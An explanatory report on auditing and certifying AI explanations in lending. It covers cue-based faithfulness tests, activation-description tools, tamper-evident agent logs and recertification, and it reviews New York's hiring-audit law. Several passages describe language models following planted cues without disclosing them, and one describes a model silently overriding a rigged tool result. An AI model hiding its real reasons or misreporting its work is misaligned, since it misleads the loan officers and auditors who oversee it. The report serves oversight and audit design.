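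A low disclosure rate does little harm if the model rarely follows the cue, so Gema and colleagues also calculate

undisclosed influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − disclosure rate)

If an assistant follows such emails half the time and admits it in 60 per cent of those cases, its undisclosed influence, meaning how often it follows an email without admitting it, is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. For an assistant that follows them 10 per cent of the time and admits it in 20 per cent of those cases, the figure is 8 per cent. The second assistant admits the influence less often but would mislead fewer officers. In the experiment, undisclosed influence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools, depending on the model.

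The bank could not rely on an instruction to fix this. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute all relevant information to its source, the gap in openness between cues from tools and cues in user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues in user messages.

The exact rates also depend on which model judges the chains of thought. Gema and colleagues used one language model as the judge and checked its verdicts with a second, which found more disclosure in all 15 models. Agreement between the two was about 0.75 on a scale like Cohen's kappa, which is good enough to compare conditions but makes it hard to set a pass mark. The study didn't cover lending, and the researchers wrote the tool calls instead of letting the models choose them.

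What an auditor learns also depends on whether they read the chain of thought or only the visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 downloadable models had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4 per cent of them, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint but the visible answer did not. Neither acknowledged it in another 11.8 per cent. A reader who saw only the answer would have learned of the hint in about a third of cases. Customers of many commercial models see only a summary of the chain of thought, so an outside auditor may need the provider's help to read the full text.

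How often a model acknowledges a cue also depends heavily on the type of cue. *Lie to Me* cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. An auditor who planted only outrageous cues, such as a remark about an applicant's religion, might greatly overestimate how open the assistant is about ordinary influences.

These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 25 and 39 per cent from 2025, because the hints, models and judges all differ. They therefore do not show whether models in general now disclose more or less than before. The newer tests do show that disclosure varies with where the cue appears, how direct it is and which text one reads. A single faithfulness score for a language model would mean little, so an auditor has to test the assistant with the kinds of document the bank uses.

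### What a model's internal activity can add

A cue test finds only the influences that the testers thought to plant. Tools that inspect a model's internal computations might suggest others. A language model represents each word fragment as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which changes from layer to layer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a way to put activations into words.

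They start with two copies of the model. The first receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is close to the original. The usual score is

share of variation recovered = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

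The tool scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models, so the descriptions lose 20 to 40 per cent of the variation. Each version of the tool also reads only one layer.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported this explanation. An auditor could use the same approach if the bank's assistant fetched a credit report and then recommended something that did not follow from it.

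However, the descriptions contain many errors. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the versions that Anthropic had released for four downloadable models. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the descriptions' claims contradicted the text the model had been reading or had no support in it. For example, one text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave several invented names.

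The descriptions were still informative enough for another language model, which saw only them, to answer questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense, with 79 to 86 per cent accuracy. They seem to convey the gist but get the details wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already recommended reading them for themes, and found that claims recurring at several points in a text were more likely to be true.

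A good reconstruction score does not show that a description's details are correct. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took descriptions from one of the released versions and replaced individual claims with false ones. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2 per cent noticeably affected the reconstruction. Dingeto calls this a lower bound because the test misses some real dependence. When Lek and colleagues retrained the tool on three models, the share of unsupported claims rose as the reconstructions improved. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain that this can happen because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does.

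These error rates also concern claims about the text, which a reader can check. An auditor would be more interested in claims about the model's reasons, which nobody can check against known correct answers. Anthropic says of the method that "we can't directly check whether an explanation is accurate".

An auditor should treat the descriptions as leads. If "self-employed" keeps appearing in them while the written reasons mention only missed payments, the auditor can change the applicant's employment status, rerun the file, and use the result as evidence. Employment may still influence the decision even if the descriptions never mention it, because its effect may lie in another layer or in the part of the activation that the description omits. The tool also requires access to the model's internals, which a bank probably cannot grant if it rents its assistant from an AI company.

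### Recording what an agent did

An assistant that uses tools to carry out several steps is usually called an agent. Its steps are easier to audit than its reasons because the software around the model can record each step as it happens. The bank could keep these records for every application.

| Part of the record | What to keep | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The bank's standing instructions, the officer's request and the model version | Whether anyone told the assistant to favour or avoid certain reasons |
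| Sources | The exact text of every document the assistant received, with the time | Whether a stated fact appears in the file |
| Tool calls | Each request, its result and any error | Whether the assistant really made the checks it mentions |
| Approvals | Who approved or changed the recommendation, when, and what they had seen | Whether an officer had time to review the case |
| Stated reasons | The recommendation and, if available, the chain of thought, as first written | Whether someone edited the reasons later |

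Suppose the record shows that the assistant fetched the credit report at 10.02, that the report listed two missed payments, that the assistant recommended refusal and that the officer approved the recommendation 40 seconds later. If the record is sound, all of that is certain, but it does not establish that the missed payments caused the recommendation. The record also contains the manager's email, and an auditor cannot tell from the record which document led the assistant to recommend refusal.

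A record can disprove a stated reason, though. If the assistant writes that it confirmed the applicant's employment and the record shows no tool call that did so, the statement is false. In the arithmetic example, a log of the tool's result would have exposed the discrepancy between 492 and 491 without anyone inspecting activations, although it could not have shown why the two numbers differed.

Existing schemes cover parts of this record. A draft requirement from HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, lists the exact input and output, the time, the user account, the origin of the request and the model version. The list omits approvals, but VDE's summary of a logging standard for the EU AI Act includes user and operator interventions among the events that trigger a log entry.

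The record is reliable only if the bank cannot alter it undetected. In *Agent Audit Trail* (2026), Sharif proposes a common logging format that links the entries in a chain. Each entry contains a hash, a short code computed from the entry before it, so changing or removing an entry breaks the link to the next one. The bank could still rebuild the whole chain with new hashes, but the certifier could detect this if the bank had to send it the latest hash every day. The chain cannot reveal events that the software never recorded, so an auditor also has to submit test applications and check whether every step appears.

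### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says it covers six areas of business risk and recommends it for uses such as agents that deal with customers or confidential data. In its *Response to Consultation* on the use of AI in finance, AIUC agreed that explainability is among the risks.

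The relevant requirement is E015. myctrl.tools' *Log model activity* reproduces a version that predates the revisions of April and July 2026. That version requires a certified organisation to log the system's processes, actions and outputs, where permitted, for purposes that include "explanation of AI system behavior". The core controls are to capture details such as inputs, processing steps and outputs, and to store the logs with suitable retention periods and access controls. Protection against tampering is supplemental, meaning optional.

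E015 therefore requires a record of actions, but outsiders can't trust that record without further checks. The typical evidence is a screenshot of the logging code, its settings or sample entries. This can show that logging is switched on, but not that it captured every tool call in a particular case. E015 also doesn't test whether the agent's stated reasons are true, so an agent could log a false explanation and still comply. Other parts of AIUC-1 may deal with explanations, so a certifier who wants to rely on the standard should check the whole current text.

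### Three checklist items for the loan assistant

The items below follow the same pattern as those for the loan letters, again with illustrative thresholds.

| Item | Requirement | Indicator and evidence | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of actions | The record contains every instruction, source, tool call, approval and stated reason, and reveals later changes | The auditor submits 100 test applications, keeps separate copies of what the tools returned, and compares them with the record. The auditor also tries to alter entries in a copy | All 100 complete, and every alteration detected |
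| Supported reasons | The stated facts match the sources and are enough, under the lending policy, to support the recommendation | Two checkers compare 100 random recommendations with their files | At least 98 of 100 |
| Disclosed influences | If a listed fact changes the recommendation, the reasons given to the officer name it | The auditor adds or changes the fact in old files and runs each version 20 times. A file counts if refusals rise by at least 10 | In at least 90 of 100 such files, most refusals name the fact |

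A certifier could use the first item now, because it requires no judgement about the model's reasoning and the test has a known error rate. A system that fails to record 5 per cent of cases properly would pass about 6 times in 1,000, but one that fails in 1 per cent would pass about 370 times in 1,000. Without the separate copies, the auditor would be comparing the bank's record with itself.

The second item is also ready for use, since checkers need only the recommendation, the sources and the policy. But it certifies only that a recommendation can be justified, so the recommendation to refuse the self-employed applicant would pass, because she did miss two payments and the policy allows refusal on that ground.

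The third item comes closest to testing the rationale, but a certifier could use it only for a short list of facts, such as postcode, employment status and remarks by bank staff. It applies to the reasons the officer reads, because a chain of thought that discloses the manager's influence doesn't help an officer who never sees it. The auditor should hide the facts in documents that the assistant fetches, where Gema and colleagues found the most undisclosed influence. The auditor should also have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

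The test is also laborious. If a planted remark changes the recommendation in 5 per cent of files, the auditor needs about 2,000 files and 80,000 runs to find 100 files in which it does. Starting with borderline applications would reduce these numbers, because a single fact is more likely to change the recommendation.

A bank that passed could get a certificate stating that, in tests with these facts, the assistant named the decisive fact in its reasons in at least 90 of 100 files. The certificate could not state that the assistant gives its true reasons, since an untested fact might have mattered more.

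## Whether a certificate stays true of a system in use

A certificate describes the system that the auditor examined, but a bank may replace that system within days. If the bank retrains its loan model every week and has one audit a year, 51 of the year's 52 versions go unexamined. The certificate may still be accurate for most of them, because a retrained model often behaves much like the one before it, but nobody knows this without checking. Other parts of the system can change too.

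### What changes after an audit

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) tested how retraining affects explanations. Using a public dataset of payments, Ozechi trained one fraud detector on early payments and four more on later periods, then ran a deletion test on the five inputs that each explanation ranked highest. Deleting the inputs chosen by the old detector's explanations still had a substantial effect on the new detectors, but consistently less than deleting those chosen by fresh explanations. The gap did not grow over time. A bank could run into this problem if it refused applicants on Friday, retrained the model over the weekend and used the new version on Monday to write the letters explaining the refusals.

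The inputs can also change while accuracy stays the same. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), the AUC of standard credit models held steady at about 0.63 to 0.66 as the data changed, but the ranking of inputs in their explanations shifted. A bank that monitored only accuracy would have missed this. Continually updating SHAP's reference data, as the paper proposes, made the explanations very stable. But if the model's reasons have really changed, the letters explaining its decisions should change too.

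Smaller changes can matter as much. An update to the SHAP software might alter a default setting. A new phone app might show only the first reason and hide the rest behind a button. The bank might start lending to students, who were not in the user test. A credit bureau might change how it calculates a score that the bank buys.

Components bought from AI companies are the least stable. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Facchini ran the study three times over 13 months, using 248,400 requests. A year after auditing four models in September 2025, Facchini found that the providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the service used for the audit. The fourth kept its name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four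 fifths of its earlier size. Successor models showed the same preference, but it differed in size and form.

Facchini studied bias, not explanations, but the result affects any certificate for the loan assistant, because a company can rent a model under the same name all year and end up with one the auditor never tested.

### A recertification rule for the loan letters

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that a certificate state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and how people use it, and define which changes require a new evaluation. It acknowledges that there is no agreement on what those changes should be for advanced AI. A certifier that deals only with loan refusals has an easier task. The numbers in the rule below are illustrative.

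The certificate would start by stating precisely what it covers. For example, it might cover loan model 4 and its weekly retrainings on the same 20 inputs, version 2.1 of the SHAP software with a named reference group, and letter template 7 in English, for refused personal loans of up to £25,000. It should also identify the version of the criteria, because auditors revise those too. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), the auditing firm Eticas records which version of its risk list each audit used. Between two versions, Eticas broadened and renamed the risk in its main worked example, so the same grade could cover different things under each version.

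A full audit after every weekly retraining would be impractical, so these updates need to be handled separately. Under EU law, the provider of a high-risk system can define the permitted updates and their expected effects beforehand and have them assessed together, as *Update Opacity* (2026) explains. An unplanned change that affects compliance can require a new assessment.

*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) proposes a way to check such limits for language models, and a certifier could adapt it. Before training an update, the developer declares where it may change decisions. The old and new versions then process the same cases, and every decision that changes outside the declared region counts as leakage. Even improvements outside that region count, because the test measures only where the update changed decisions.

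The bank, whose limit is 10 per cent, could declare that retraining may change decisions only for people whom the certified version scored between 8 and 12 per cent. Suppose 1,700 of the latest 2,000 applicants fall outside that band and the new version changes the decision for 9 of them. Leakage is then 9/1,700, or about 0.5 per cent, which passes if the leakage limit is 1 per cent. Each new version has to be compared with the certified one, because if the bank compared it only with last week's, changes of 0.5 per cent could add up to about a quarter of all decisions in a year.

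A decision can also stay the same while its reasons change. *Delta-Audit* (2025) therefore compares how much each input contributes in the old and new versions of a model. *CredWise* (2026) sets out a similar test for lending, using the rank correlation between one year's list of important inputs and the next year's. The bank could report how many refusals have a new first reason. A large number would justify a closer look, though it would not prove that the letters are wrong.

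*CredWise* also measures changes in the applicants themselves with the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (share now − share at audit) × ln(share now / share at audit)

The sum runs over groups of applicants. Suppose that at the time of the audit 50 per cent had low debt, 30 per cent medium and 20 per cent high, and that the shares are now 30, 30 and 40 per cent. The index is 0.10 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.24. An index of zero would mean no change in the shares.

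| Change | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Weekly retraining within the declared limits | Automatic tests before the bank uses the new version |
| A new input, type of model, explanation method or reference group | A new audit of the model and the letters |
| A new template, language or app | A new user test and a new check for honesty |
| A new loan product or group of applicants | A new user test, and a fidelity test on that group |
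| A PSI above 0.2 for any input | A repeat of the fidelity test within a month |
| An unannounced change by a supplier | Suspension until the affected tests pass |

The automatic tests need larger samples than the annual audit. Suppose a bank's letters are right 97 per cent of the time, and it takes the checklist's 100-letter fidelity test, which has a 95 per cent threshold, every week. Its chance of failing at least once a year would be about 99 per cent. With 1,000 letters per test, the yearly chance of a false alarm drops to about 1 per cent. The bank can generate these letters from stored applications before it puts a new version into use.

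Test letters may differ from the ones applicants receive, so the certifier should also draw ten letters a week from those actually sent. If half of a week's letters are wrong, the ten will almost certainly include a bad one. If a tenth are wrong, the chance of drawing at least one bad letter is 65 per cent in the first week and 98.5 per cent after four weeks. Every quarter, the certifier should read the complaints the bank upheld about the reasons it gave, since these can reveal problems, such as mixed-up files, that rerunning the model cannot detect.

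If the new version failed an automatic test, the bank could not use it. If letters already sent turned out to be wrong, the certifier would suspend the certificate and withdraw it if the bank did not fix the fault within 30 days. If the bank hid a change, the certifier would withdraw the certificate immediately. A public register would show each certificate's status, and the bank would have to write again to everyone who might have received a wrong letter since the last successful test.

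### Evidence spread across three companies

Suppose one company supplies the loan model, another supplies the explanation software and the bank makes the decisions. None of the three has everything an auditor needs to reproduce an old refusal.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What the contract has to secure |
|---|---|---|
| Every version of the model, and records of its training | The model supplier | Storage of old versions, access for the auditor and notice of changes |
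| The explanation software, its settings and its list of changes | The software supplier | The right to keep using the certified version |
| Applications, scores, letters, overrides and complaints | The bank | The right to share them with the auditor |

A pipeline like the one built for CertX can store the versions, but only if the supplier uses one. The bank should agree on these terms with the supplier before buying the model, because it will have little bargaining power afterwards.

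Notice periods also belong in the contract. Facchini found that AI companies promise between zero and six months' notice of changes, usually in documents they can edit at any time. In both cases Facchini could check, the provider had missed its own deadline. Facchini recommends that every response identify the model version that produced it, and that new audits be triggered by changes to the model rather than by a fixed schedule. A bank that runs a downloaded model on its own computers avoids most of this problem because it decides when the model changes.

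The bank therefore needs to record, for each decision, the inputs, the model and software versions, the settings, the score, the letter as sent and any change by an officer. These records contain personal data, which the GDPR allows the bank to keep only for as long as its purposes require. The EU's AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep their logs for at least six months, but a bank that deleted each record after six months would have no records from the first half of the year at its next annual audit.

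Removing names only partly protects applicants, since income, debt and postcode together can identify someone. Rounding the numbers would protect them better, but a rerun needs the exact values, because even a small change could move an applicant across the 10 per cent limit. A reasonable compromise is to keep full records, with names stored separately, until the next audit is complete and the time for complaints has passed. After that, the bank would keep only the test results and the model versions, which contain far less personal data.

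### Who pays the auditor

The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. Banning fees that depend on the result removes the most direct incentive to pass a client, but an auditor who fails clients may still lose their business. A certification scheme could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors from an approved list, paying them from a common fund and replacing them every few years.

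In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a firm that sells AI assurance calls for stricter rules. She objects that a White House accord of September 2026, under which AI companies agreed to independent assessments, does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She also warns that a firm should not assess controls it helped to design. These are sensible points, but higher entry requirements would also protect established firms like hers from competition.

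Eticas has a commercial interest too. Galdon Clavell and colleagues publish its main risk categories and one fully worked example but keep most of the thresholds private. They argue for grading a system by its worst result, which avoids the averaging problem described earlier. However, clients and regulators cannot tell how hard it is to earn an A without seeing the thresholds.

Accreditation, in which a separate body checks the certifiers, is meant to solve this. The UK has many assurance firms but little of this oversight. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) counted more than 524 companies in the market, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third-party firms were a relatively small part of it, according to DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising the roadmap, reports that the UK Accreditation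 Service had not accredited the existing certifications for AI assurance, and that firms struggle to find people who know machine learning, law and ethics, data governance and technical standards. An explainability audit would also need someone who can run user studies.

The UK government responded by promising a consortium to develop an AI assurance profession, a skills framework and an innovation fund. The accountants' institute ICAEW says the roadmap considers three models for quality control, including professional certification or registration. According to BCS, the professional body for computing, the consortium's first-year tasks include the skills framework and a voluntary code of ethics, probably backed by a register. A voluntary code would help careful buyers, but a bank that wanted a lenient audit could hire an auditor outside the register.

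### What recertification might cost

DSIT's figures give the size of the market but not the price of an audit, so a lender has to estimate the cost from the work involved. Suppose a full audit takes 40 days at £1,000 a day and the user test adds £6,000 in payments to applicants, for a total of £46,000. Auditing all 52 versions would then cost about £2.4 million, while one full audit with 12 days of monitoring spread over the year would cost £58,000. These rates are assumptions, but the first option costs about 40 times as much as the second, which shows why automatic tests have to cover most versions.

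A cost of £58,000 works out at £2.90 per refusal for a bank that refuses 20,000 people a year, but £116 for a lender that refuses 500. Desai also warns that expensive assessments could exclude smaller firms. As with the test of loan officers, small lenders that use the same system could share the work, and each would then pay only for checking its own data and the letters it sends.

### New York City's hiring audits

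New York City provides the best evidence on what happens when a law requires audits of algorithms. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit's main statistic is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum, although US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

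For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (about 5 per cent) and candidate notices from 13 (about 3 per cent). The others did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

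Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected 116 audits from 44 published reports. In 83 per cent of the audits, data on race or sex were missing for some candidates. One audit used scores from a random-number generator as test data, so its results did not show how the tool treated people. The team could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones, and some employers had overwritten the old report at the same web address. Without version numbers, readers could not tell whether a result had changed because the tool had changed.

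The city did little about this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review that New York State's comptroller published in December 2025. City officials had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same group. When the staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's hotline, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the responsible department.

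Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and publication. They write for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. They say the city fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. The city said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. Enforcement may now improve, as the law firm WilmerHale expects a tougher approach under a new commissioner with more money and staff (*Don't Try This in New York City*, 2026).

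Several of these problems would also affect explainability audits. A company could claim that its system is out of scope, choose a lenient auditor or publish a report that does not identify the version tested. Suppliers are a problem for both kinds of audit. Most New York employers rent their hiring tools, yet the law puts duties only on the employers. Wright and colleagues note that usually neither the employer nor its auditor has access to the supplier's system and training data. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, version numbers and permanent copies of old reports, all of which would suit the loan letters.

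Other findings carry over less well. Missing data on race or sex can ruin a bias audit, which compares outcomes between groups, but an auditor can test a letter's fidelity without that data. The auditor does need to rerun the model and test the letters on readers, which is harder to do from a spreadsheet of past results. Each refused borrower also receives the explanation being audited, so she can give it to an auditor or point out a false statement in it. A job candidate, by contrast, cannot learn a tool's impact ratio from her own rejection. Complaints might therefore reveal more about letters than about bias, if they reach someone who investigates.

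### The audits Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois will test some of the remedies New York lacked. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to commission an independent audit every year from 2028 if their annual revenues exceed $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report and send the redacted copy to the state. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

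An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need, though developers may insist that auditors inspect them at the developers' premises. The report must describe the methods, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. Auditors need "demonstrated competence", but the audit clause does not name a body to check it.

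These audits check whether developers follow their own plans for preventing catastrophes, not whether anyone can explain a model's decisions. But they will show whether auditors chosen and paid by powerful clients report failures publicly, and whether a yearly audit is useful for models that change more often. If every report published in the first few years finds substantial compliance, it will be hard to tell whether the developers behaved well or the auditors were lenient.

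### Whether certificates create false assurance

A certificate can do harm if people trust it too much. An applicant who sees a seal on the bank's website may not challenge a letter she otherwise would have. Gerchick and colleagues found exaggerated claims about audits in New York. One supplier wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the published version did not even give the number of candidates in each group. Desai, writing about her own industry, warns that customers may mistake a favourable but narrow report for a broad endorsement.

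New York's experience suggests that a narrow scope and publication are not enough on their own to limit the damage, though supporters of certification can cite both as safeguards, along with the threat of withdrawal. The city's audits measured only a few ratios for sex and race, and employers had to publish the results, yet companies still made sweeping claims about them. A narrow scope protects only people who know about it, and few job candidates or loan applicants will read a technical report.

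Withdrawing a certificate is a stronger safeguard if someone checks the system between audits. Suppose a fault starts at a random time between two annual audits and spoils every refusal letter from then on. On average, about 10,000 of the year's 20,000 refused applicants would receive a bad letter before the next audit. Checking a sample of letters every week would limit the number to about 400. An annual certificate without monitoring deserves much of the criticism, but under the rule set out above, a serious fault would make the certificate misleading for only a short time. Rarer faults would take longer to detect, and a fault that the criteria do not cover could go undetected indefinitely.

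The certifier can also let the bank use the seal only if each letter carries a statement that applicants will understand, such as "In independent tests, at least 95 of every 100 letters gave the correct main reason. Yours may be wrong, and you can ask us to check it." A bank that shortened this to "certified explainable AI" would lose the certificate.
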